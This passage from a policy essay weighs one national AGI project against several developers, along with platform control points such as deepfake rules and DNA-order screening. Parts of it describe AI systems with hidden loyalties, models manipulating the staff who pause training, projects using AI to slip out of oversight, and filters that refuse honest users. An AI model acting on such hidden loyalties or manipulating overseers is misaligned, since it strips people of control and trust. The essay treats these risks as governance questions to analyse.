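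Here a is the number of entry points that every project has regardless of size, and b is the number added by each employee. If a is 50 and b is one for every 20 employees, the totals are:

| Arrangement | Total staff | Entry points |
|---|---|---|
| Three projects of 2,000 people | 6,000 | 450 |
| One project | 6,000 | 350 |
| One project | 8,000 | 450 |
| One project | 10,000 | 550 |

A merger that keeps the same staff removes 100 entry points, but if the merged project grows beyond 8,000 people, it has more entry points than the three separate projects had. If each entry point has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being breached each year, the three projects together have a 36 percent chance of at least one breach in a given year. A single project has a 30 percent chance with 6,000 staff and a 42 percent chance with 10,000.

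A single project would probably be better protected at each point, because it would have a larger budget and access to the government's best security. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face stronger attacks, and face them before its defences were ready. In the example with 6,000 staff, the merger's advantage would disappear if stronger attacks raised the chance of a breach at each point by 29 percent.

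Governments can also help several projects protect themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. That finding supports government involvement in security, but officials could provide security or require it at each company without merging them.

Davidson and Hadshar judge that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and they cannot say which effect is larger. They expect centralisation to protect weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the resources for a difficult theft and the strongest motive. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but gives no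 evidence. If it is, those companies' separate projects do not yet have the security that Davidson and Hadshar expect the government to provide or require.

### Power in the hands of one project

A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no competitor to restrain it. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world's AI capabilities would fall further behind. The project and the government would also be less independent of each other, because a president can supervise one project more closely than five.

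In an extreme case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. Davidson and Hadshar are particularly concerned about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone. If the army or the civil service used such a system, its controllers could turn it against the government. Detecting a secret loyalty takes technical expertise, and a merger leaves fewer independent organisations that have it.

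Suppose each independent team that examines a system has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. One team would miss it 70 percent of the time, while five teams would all miss it only 17 percent of the time. A single project could admit five outside teams, but it could later shut them out. Rival developers would keep their expertise and their reasons to look for abuse whatever the project decided.

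Good design could reduce how much a single project concentrates power. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media, and require it to disclose its capabilities and risk analyses. Davidson and Hadshar consider these measures less reliable than competition, because competing companies share their technology to survive, whereas a monopoly could stop sharing if the policy changed. They conclude that a single project would still make power more concentrated, by a little or a great deal depending on its design.

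### Their verdict and what it depends on

Davidson and Hadshar think it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would do net harm, because they expect the danger from concentrated power to outweigh any gains in safety or security. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

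The guess depends partly on an estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, is below 10 percent. Suppose one project would cut the risk of such a catastrophe by a fifth but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by five percentage points. Someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad would reject the project if the original risk of catastrophe were 10 percent, because that risk would fall by only two points, but would accept it if the original risk were 50 percent, because it would fall by ten.

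A high estimate of that risk does not always lead to support for a national project, though. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default outcome if companies or governments soon build AI far more capable than people. They still reject an American project that races for global control. They prefer to build the technical and legal means to stop AI development worldwide, and eventually to use them. They rate four scenarios as follows:

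| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Davidson and Hadshar's judgements, not measurements. They think the one clear advantage of a national project over today's light regulation is that it keeps dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other malicious users. They expect it to raise the risks of war and lock-in, and do not expect it to solve the problem of control. The table has no row for several strictly regulated companies, the alternative they think could work.

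Some supporters of a single project argue that centralisation will happen anyway, so it is better to plan it well. Davidson and Hadshar answer that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI costs $10 billion and the market is worth $25 billion, two companies can split the revenue and both profit. If training costs $18 billion, only one can. They concede that a leader whose AI improves itself might gain a decisive advantage, but suggest preventing this with outside oversight and rules on sharing models. A government can also pursue its security interests through defence contracts with several companies.

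### Whether only a monopoly can contain indefensible weapons

The forum essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues more directly for monopoly. It says that advanced AI could enable people to make cheap and extremely destructive weapons, some with no practical defence. For example, an attacker could overwhelm a country prepared for one pandemic by starting two. Mutual deterrence also becomes less reliable as more people have such weapons, and falling AI training costs will let more people develop them. The essay concludes that a central authority must gain a decisive lead and stop everyone else in advance. It predicts that the United States and China will do this together, while letting the public use AI systems that refuse dangerous requests.

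This goes further than the non-proliferation position of Hendrycks and colleagues, who did not propose a single holder. If the essay is right about the weapons, the case for keeping them from terrorists is strong, but doing so does not require a monopoly. In the earlier model, three holders that each have a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster create a combined risk of about 3 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single holder. A monopoly is safer than three holders only if it adds less than about two percentage points of other catastrophic risk per year, including the risk that somebody uses it to seize power.

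A single AI project with a monopoly would have to monitor everyone else to prevent them from training dangerous models. Governments could use the same monitoring to enforce limits on three licensed developers instead. The monitoring, rather than the merging of developers into one project, would keep AI-enabled weapons from terrorists. A monopoly would still have an advantage if even one additional careful developer posed an unacceptable risk, for example because a single accident could kill everyone.

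The essay accepts that a monopoly would concentrate power, but argues that most people might still live well, because AI could make goods so cheap that the rulers would need only a little altruism to keep everyone comfortable. A commenter replies that people also have an urge to dominate others, often stronger than their altruism, and that comfort without power does not last. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let them threaten their rulers, and that cheap offensive weapons therefore benefit ordinary people.

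The commenter's warning about rulers is persuasive, but the remedy of giving everyone access to weapons is not, because threats that can restrain a ruler who wants to survive do not restrain a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. Preserving independent courts, legislatures and developers is a safer way to limit the monopolist.

### Safety features for a national project

Drawing on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for the United States to adopt if it centralises AGI development: reporting of dangers, procedures for pausing, an independent board, audits and risk monitoring, a division for dealing with rival states, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on the use of AI to automate research. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise.

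Technical teams would report to project leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go directly to the president and the relevant teams. Hastings-Woodhouse bases this on CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time for urgent messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

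Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run. It would work as follows:

1. The employee alerts a designated official, who stops the run. This official has no contact with the model while on duty, so that the model cannot manipulate them.
2. Within about an hour, the employee justifies the pause to the compliance and risk teams.
3. If the teams find the concern credible, they pass it to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within hours.
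4. If nobody resolves the concern earlier, the board decides whether the run may continue.

The project would also need board approval before training, after the main stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and before the model received new powers such as internet access. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers do not yet know how to make a complete safety case for far more advanced models, so she expects the project to pause. A single project has an advantage here because no less cautious domestic rival could overtake it during a pause, although China still might.

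Employees who disagreed with a decision could take their case to an expert panel anonymously, through a representative. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, including contractors, because the "substantial and specific danger" that the current standard requires may be hard to prove for AI.

### Why these checks may fail

The design deals better with accidents and with honest leaders who lack information than with leaders who want to misuse the project. Most reports go to people inside the project or the executive branch, who might themselves be planning to seize power. Congress would give the board its legal authority, but the board would still need officials, soldiers or courts to enforce a decision that the project ignored. Davidson and Hadshar likewise say they have seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had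 enormous power.

This problem gets worse as the project advances. At first, the project depends on people who can refuse to cooperate, such as researchers, chip suppliers and the legislators who fund it. As AI systems take over its research, researchers resigning en masse would do less to stop it. If its systems could also earn money or break into other networks, Congress would have less influence over it too. The board's limits on automated research could slow this change, but only while the project obeyed the board.

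Checks on a leading AI developer are harder to remove if they leave other organisations with capable AI. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central project could carry out only the main stage of training and safety tests, then share models near the frontier with several companies that adapt and sell them. To stop any leading developer from gaining a decisive advantage, they also suggest making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute is processing power adjusted for better algorithms.

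Companies that had bought weights could keep using those models to examine the project's systems and expose abuse, even if the project stopped selling new ones. The project couldn't take the weights back, so supervised rivals that held them would be a useful check on it. But thieves would have more places to steal weights from, and weights are dangerous in criminals' hands because they can't be taken back.

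### An international project

Sharing a project between governments makes it harder for any one of them to take over. Finke considers an agreement between NATO members and China to limit the computing power used to train AI. Creating a global project would be one possible condition for relaxing the agreement. The signatories could then divide the project's effort between capabilities and safety without fear of rivals, while everyone outside the project would remain under the original limit. Finke notes that in 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed a globally monitored project as one condition for ending such an agreement.

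Finke finds that the existence of a global project is easy to verify but only moderately informative about whether AI has become safe enough to develop further. The project also does poorly on national sovereignty, because it could become more powerful than any single member, and on precedent, because it would need cooperation that may be unprecedented. If the agreement required a particular country to join before limits on AI development were lifted, that country could keep them in force by refusing.

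Finke therefore recommends an agreement that does not depend on a global project. It would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the other members would have some time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

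The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a less equal arrangement in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would influence only a few important decisions. Countries that provided more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on a board and vote in proportion to their stakes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) compares this with Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964. A country with a 60 percent stake could win any simple-majority vote alone, so smaller members' protection would depend on which decisions needed a larger majority.

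In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill tentatively considers an international project feasible and desirable. He acknowledges that such a project could be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development. He still thinks a design is worth preparing, in case political opinion changes suddenly and leaders act in a hurry.

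In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes instead that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, with protection against expropriation and shareholders from many countries sharing the benefits. He argues that this would be more practical than a national or international project, especially if AGI arrives soon. But owning shares would not give anyone possession of the model. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* adds that the plan assumes governments will not nationalise the companies, an assumption that is least certain when the technology matters most to national security.

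### How close governments are in December 2026

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The government has so far chosen coordination instead, and no American agency has merged the frontier developers or taken over their work.

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes it as a task force, not a research laboratory. It coordinates federal policy, although its name resembles that of a national project, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Counted from the announcement, that deadline is 1 February 2027. The other members named include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel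 office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's main work as coordinating AI-related investigations and prosecutions, and serving as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Neither body has a known mandate to train frontier models. Together they put more of the government's AI policy under a few officials, which could make a later takeover easier to organise.

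The nearest thing to a pooled national effort is the Genesis Mission, the federal programme that combines scientific data. Townhall reports that leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing to it. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100, that would buy a year's use of about 137,000 chips, roughly two-thirds of the 200,000 in Colossus. This is a large contribution to science, but each company still develops its own frontier models.

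Opinion outside the government is divided. In June, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed both state control and state ownership. By October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman was arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that such a dangerous technology should not belong to a few rich men.

Congress is more likely to regulate several developers than to merge them. 80,000 Hours reports that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes, so Democrats would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. 80,000 Hours also expects both parties to support requiring companies to protect their model weights before they train more powerful models, and possibly protecting whistleblowers. Both measures would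 address weaknesses that Davidson and Hadshar identify and leave rival developers in place.

An international project is further away. Finke says efforts to agree on limits are at a very early stage, and a global project would need governments to agree on much more, including who pays, who votes and who may use the results.

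## Applications and the platforms that carry their effects

Even if a single project trained every frontier model, thousands of companies could still build products on its models. Starting one of these companies costs far less than making chips or training a model, because the company can pay per use for an existing model and add its own instructions, data and design. Each company knows what its product is for, so a health regulator can set a maximum error rate for tools that read medical scans without affecting tools that write software. However, the regulator has to find and check every company that sells a scan reader.

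### How concentrated applications are

A layer with many firms can still contain concentrated markets. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) estimates visits to chatbot websites, and Fortune (2026) gives market shares for chatbot apps. JetBrains, which sells a rival coding tool, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI scribes, by market share* repeats a venture capital firm's figures for medical scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. The last column of the table gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated from these figures.

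| Market | What the percentages measure | Leading products | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot websites | Visits to the seven largest, October 2026 | ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | About 3,970 |
| Chatbot apps | App market share, early 2026 | ChatGPT 45.3%, Gemini 25.2%, Grok 15.2% | Over 2,900 |
| Coding tools | Developers using each at work, mid-2026 | Claude Code 39%, GitHub Copilot 21%, Codex 16% | Roughly 960 to 1,950 |
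| Medical scribes | Share of a $600 million market | Microsoft 33%, Abridge 30%, Ambience 13% | About 2,300 |

The figure for coding tools is a range because many developers use several tools, so the percentages overlap. Claude Code is the main tool of 31 percent of developers, which alone adds 961 points. The upper figure assumes that each rival is the main tool of as many of its users as possible.

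The markets for chatbots and medical scribes are well above the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration, but leading products lose market share much faster than in chipmaking. ChatGPT had 76.5 percent of chatbot website visits in February 2025, when the concentration index was about 6,040. Use of Claude Code more than doubled between January and mid-2026, and use of Codex rose fivefold. Rock Health's *Disrupting the disruptor* describes how the software companies Doximity and Oracle entered the medical scribe market, Doximity with a free product. However, many new products run on the same few models, so a new application company does not always add a new source of AI.

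Market share also overstates how much a chatbot company can prevent by refusing requests, because someone it refuses can often ask another chatbot within a minute. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD.AI team, found that people who visit smaller chatbot sites almost always visit ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini too.

### Harms that depend on context

An electricity company employee and a fraudster might both ask a model for a short, urgent message telling customers that a payment has failed and that they must follow a link to avoid losing their electricity. The model may give both the same text, but the fraudster's link leads to a copy of the company's website. The fraudster's message is unlawful because of who sends it and where the link goes, and the model's developer can't see either of these.

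A developer that tries to block the fraud will therefore block many honest users. Suppose that one in 1,000 such requests is fraudulent, and that a filter catches 90 percent of these but also refuses 5 percent of the honest ones. In a million requests, it would block 900 fraudulent requests and 49,950 honest ones, or more than 55 honest requests for each fraudulent one. A fraudster who was refused could still write the message by hand or use an open model.

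Companies closer to the victim have better information. An email provider can check whether the sender of an email from an electricity company's address controls that address, and a bank can see that a payment is going to an account opened yesterday. Either can stop the fraud without judging how persuasive the message is.

Blocking a capability at the model works better for harms that anyone can recognise without context. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whoever makes it and for whatever purpose. A developer that blocks it loses no legitimate customers, so a blunt upstream rule has little downside. The block still fails if users can download the model and remove its safeguards.

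Most capabilities have both harmful and legitimate uses. Detailed knowledge of viruses can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, and an image generator that can draw nudes can produce art or a fake nude of a colleague. A legislature can regulate particular uses of such capabilities. Illinois, for example, has banned AI therapy chatbots but not chatbots that help with homework.

When rules apply to uses of AI, a health chatbot that answers questions about insurance and symptoms may face conflicting rules from two agencies, while a product outside every agency's field may face none. Responsibility is also hard to assign. If a user follows false medical advice, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein would generally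 hold developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures, such as invented facts, and users for deliberate misuse.

### Platforms as the last control point

Many harmful plans need more than a model's output, such as an audience, a payment or a physical product. The companies that supply these are often fewer and easier to identify than the people who have a copy of a model.

| Platform | What an attacker needs from it | What it can refuse | A way round it |
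|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | A large audience | To carry or recommend a post | Smaller sites and private messages |
| App store | Easy installation | To list an app | A website |
| Payment firm | Income | To process payments | Cryptocurrency |
| Online marketplace | Materials or equipment | To complete a sale | Another seller |
| DNA synthesis company | Genetic material made to order | To fill an order | A supplier that does not screen |

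Platforms already keep records and follow rules on consumer protection and money laundering, which legislators could extend to AI. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests that marketplaces could verify who buys certain chemicals or laboratory equipment and report suspicious patterns, as banks do. It also cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's proposal that AI agents carry identifying credentials, similar to licence plates, so that marketplaces could look more closely at what they buy. A criminal would not give an agent a credential, so the proposal mainly helps with agents whose owners are honest but careless.

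Scale makes screening difficult. If a marketplace handled a billion legitimate sales and wrongly blocked one in 1,000, it would block a million purchases. Screening works best where dangerous requests are distinctive and orders are few enough for a person to review the doubtful ones. DNA synthesis comes much closer to meeting these conditions than social media does.

### Synthetic intimate images

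Anyone with an open image model can turn a photograph of someone into a fake nude. A website can run one without the model developer's permission, so regulators have to act against the website or the services that spread its images.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), has acted against both large and small companies. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after reports that people were using the Grok chatbot's X account to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue. The percentage is larger for any company with revenue above £180 million.

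Nine months later, Ofcom had gathered a lot of evidence but had not issued even a provisional decision. In the meantime, X had limited the Grok account's image tools to paying users. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Grok's developer had also stopped British users of the separate Grok service from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content.

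Pressure on one company therefore led to new limits for all its British users before any fine. The limits may have been inadequate, however. CNA also reports that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

Speed is also easier to measure than results. In May, X agreed to review British users' reports of suspected hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 percent of them within 48 hours. X met both targets, according to its first quarterly report, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively it removes illegal posts.

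The case against a small site ended sooner but achieved less. Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to check users' ages on Undress.cc, a "nudification" site that uses AI to undress people in photographs. In setting the fine, Ofcom considered that the company had made the site unavailable to British users. This kept British children off the site, but someone in another country could still use it to make a fake nude of a British person.

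By January 2026, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms under the Online Safety Act and issued six fines, including £1 million against the pornography company AVS Group. These totals include several kinds of breach, so they don't show how well the law controls fake nudes. In February, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, the British government announced that technology companies would have to remove abusive images within 48 hours and that all AI chatbot providers would have duties regarding illegal content. The government was already planning a new offence covering nudification apps, which would let enforcers act against the tool itself without relying on missing age checks.

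American law concentrates on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and, according to Newsroom America, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites victims to report platforms that miss the deadline.

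This system gives attackers a time advantage. Thakker (2026), in *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry*, explains that platforms look for copies of an image by comparing hashes, digital fingerprints that change when the image is altered. AI can make thousands of altered versions, and the victim may need to report each one. At five minutes per request, reporting 1,000 versions would take 83 hours. Some hashing methods tolerate small changes, but none recognises a completely new fake of the same person. If platforms searched for similar images themselves, victims would have much less of this work to do.

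App stores and payment firms can act before anyone makes an image. According to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a law firm's article, people had downloaded nudification apps 483 million times by April 2026, and the apps had earned over $122 million. That is about 25 cents per download, so losing a payment service could make some of them unprofitable. In the most serious British cases, a court can order payment providers and advertisers to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it, according to Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026). Such an order can affect a site even when its owner is abroad and ignores fines.

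None of these measures stops someone who makes an image with an open model at home and sends it to a few classmates. But removing an image from the largest platforms reduces the harm, because fewer people see it. In the holder model, this lowers L, the average loss, even if the number of people who can make such images keeps growing.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material from a sequence that the customer supplies. A model might help someone to design a dangerous virus, but the design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make screening compulsory, as Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, report. A screened order would go through these stages:

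1. The customer sends the sequence and says where to deliver the DNA.
2. The supplier verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it. A university laboratory can name a supervisor and a project.
3. Software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which could help somebody create a dangerous pathogen.
4. If there is a match, trained staff examine the order. A vaccine researcher may receive material that the supplier would refuse to an unknown buyer.
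5. If the explanation is inadequate, the supplier refuses the order and keeps a record of it.

A rule based only on the sequence would block vaccine research, because the same viral gene can be harmless in one laboratory and dangerous in another. Checking only the customer would miss a dishonest employee of a respectable institution.

A buyer could also split an order for a dangerous genetic sequence among several suppliers so that none recognises it. Rocco, in *ARI endorses bipartisan legislation to screen gene synthesis orders*, says the bill would require safeguards against this. Suppliers would need a way to compare orders, much as cloud providers would need to combine records to find a training run spread over several data centres.

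The American Enterprise Institute identifies a gap in screening coverage for work that receives no federal funding. The bill would close it by covering every supplier that sells to American customers. It would also require audits and adversarial tests, in which testers try to get dangerous orders past the screening. These tests matter because screening against a list can miss a sequence that looks unfamiliar but has the same function as a listed one, and AI design tools may make such sequences easier to produce.

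A single supplier that does not screen orders can undo much of the protection provided by those that do. Suppose 19 of 20 suppliers screen and catch 95 percent of dangerous orders. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would succeed about 10 percent of the time, but one who knew which supplier did not screen would succeed every time. If that supplier also screened to the same standard, the informed attacker's chance on a single order would fall to 5 percent. Persuading the twentieth supplier to screen can therefore do more to stop a well-informed attacker than persuading the first 19.

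Even universal screening needs suppliers to share what they learn. If an attacker tried ten suppliers in turn, each with an independent 95 percent chance of catching the order, the chance that at least one missed it would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent

If the first supplier to refuse alerted the other nine, the attacker would have little more than the original 5 percent chance. Centralising information about refusals could therefore improve security without merging any suppliers.

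Benchtop synthesisers create a different gap because they let a laboratory make DNA itself, so no supplier sees each order. Control moves back to the sale of the machine, as it does for chips. A manufacturer can check the first buyer and build screening into the software, but the buyer may resell the machine or tamper with it. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill also covers companies that make and distribute synthesis equipment. That would cover new machines, but those already in laboratories would be harder to regulate.

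Screening could have a large benefit because it works whatever model the attacker has. Suppose that 10,000 people can run a capable biological model and each has a 0.01 percent chance of attempting an attack in a given year, for an expected total of one attempt a year. If half the attempts would otherwise succeed, and screening stops 90 percent of those, successful attacks would fall from one every two years to one every twenty. Reducing the number of people who can run the model to 1,000 would have the same effect, but nobody could do that after the developer had published the weights.

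These numbers are invented, and they assume that attackers cannot find an unscreened source. Gaps matter more here than for intimate images. A fake nude loses some of its audience even if only half of all websites remove it, but a determined buyer who is refused by half of all suppliers can go to the others, and one success could start a pandemic.

### Costs to speech, privacy and access

Platforms that block harmful material also block lawful material. A platform risks a penalty for leaving up an image it should have removed, but usually a much smaller one for removing a lawful image. Thakker expects platforms to respond to the Take It Down Act as they did to earlier American laws against online sex trafficking, when several sites banned sex workers altogether. Many of those workers lost income and ways to screen clients safely. The new act also does not require anyone to verify a removal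 request, so a rival or harasser could use it to get lawful pictures removed.

American courts limit what legislators can prohibit. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because they could also suppress parody and satire. Grok's developer has sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns such apps but considers the ban far too broad. A law against publishing fake nudes without consent would restrict less lawful expression than a ban on every tool that can make them, but it would apply only once an image had been published.

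Identity checks harm some customers more than others. A sex worker who shows identification to a website may lose the anonymity that protects them from violent clients, while a university biologist loses little by proving where they work. DNA orders can also reveal a company's unpublished research, so suppliers cannot simply share complete lists of what they sell. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* says the bill would require suppliers to support privacy-protecting methods of detecting split orders.

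Control points also give private companies power over people who have broken no law. A payment firm or an app store may drop a lawful business because checking it costs more than it brings in, and the business may have no alternative. The British procedure gives more protection because a regulator must persuade a court before it can force a payment firm to withdraw, but the firm can still choose to withdraw earlier. Legislators could require large payment firms and app stores to give reasons and hear appeals when they exclude a business.

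## How concentration at one layer affects the others

Concentration spreads between layers of the AI stack through common failure, in which one fault disables many firms, and through market power. A supplier that competes with its customers may profit from their failure, which gives it a reason to use its position at one layer to win sales at another. A payment firm, by contrast, seldom profits from the failure of a lawful business it drops.

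### How a lower layer gains power over a higher one

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a small oligopoly controls the technologies underneath AI applications, even though new applications seem to appear every day. ChatGPT, for example, needs Microsoft's cloud, which needs chips from Nvidia and TSMC.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explain why economies of scale push the model layer towards a few firms as well. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it serves:

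average cost = (training cost ÷ number of customers) + cost of serving one customer

Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $5 a year. A developer with 10 million customers has an average cost of $105, and one with 100 million has an average cost of $15. The smaller firm can't match the larger one's price. If serving a customer costs $100 instead, the averages are $200 and $110, so the larger firm's relative advantage is much smaller. AI agents that work for hours use far more computing than a chatbot, which may weaken the pressure towards monopoly.

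A firm that controls a lower layer can harm rivals above it without refusing to serve them. Suppose a cloud company sells its own model and also charges an independent developer $100 per customer for computing that costs $60 to provide. Both companies have another $20 of costs per customer, so the independent has to charge $120 to break even, while the cloud company needs only $80. If the cloud company charges $115 for its model, it makes $35 per customer, and the independent can match that price only at a loss. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze.

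The squeeze also reduces the cloud company's own profit. The company would have made $40 by selling computing to the independent, so it gives up $5 on every customer it takes, and it would earn less than $40 at any price below $120. Squeezing an equally efficient rival is therefore profitable only if it brings some later gain, perhaps because the rival closes and prices rise, or because the rival would otherwise have built its own data centres. An authority assessing whether an integrated firm is likely to abuse its position should look for that later gain, since owning two layers is not enough to create it.

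Suppliers can also exert pressure by means other than price. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, notes that demand for AI computing often exceeds supply, so a supplier can reward a customer with earlier delivery. It also lists bundling, partnerships too small to require merger approval, and deals in which a large firm hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the company. Competition authorities in its member countries have taken little action so far.

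### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says the platform has more than 18 million users, who share over 3 million models, and that more than 200,000 companies find or deploy AI there. Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor (Nolan, 2026, *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia*).

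Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's. That rules out the most obvious favouritism, but not subtler kinds. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) cites commenters who pointed out that Nvidia could make models on the platform run fastest on its own hardware. Rival chip designers use Hugging Face to test and tune their products, so they would depend on a competitor. Nvidia is also the platform's largest contributor of open models, so it would own both the platform and many of the models on it.

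An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) argues that Hugging Face might lose developers if it visibly favoured one chip, which gives Nvidia a reason to keep the platform neutral. Open models also increase demand for Nvidia's chips, so the purchase could support decentralisation of models while strengthening concentration in chips. Nolan mentions that Nvidia may also have a reason to steer customers, because it has guaranteed computing deals for other companies and could use the platform to sell any capacity they leave unused.

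The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October. The report's two unnamed sources describe a wider investigation that began under President Biden and covers several of Nvidia's deals for software and technology close to its chips. Officials have explored whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a start-up whose technology it licensed and whose engineers it hired in 2025. Such an offer would combine three of the practices on the OECD's list. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

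Events since September have shown how much the promises depend on Nvidia's management. Huang resigned in November, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports doubts about whether his successor would share his enthusiasm for open models. By 3 December, Huang was chief executive again and testifying to the Senate. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how it treats rivals on the platform.

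### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

In the second case, a model developer threatened to stop supplying an application. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company that makes the coding tool Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that on 12 November it would stop supplying models to Cursor.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives security and trust as the reasons for the decision. The company said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought the social network, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company violated OpenAI's terms. It also said it had to ensure that customers used its forthcoming Astra model properly. These concerns are serious for a model with such strong cyberattack capabilities. But OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding tool that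 competes with Cursor, and outsiders cannot tell how much that commercial interest influenced the decision.

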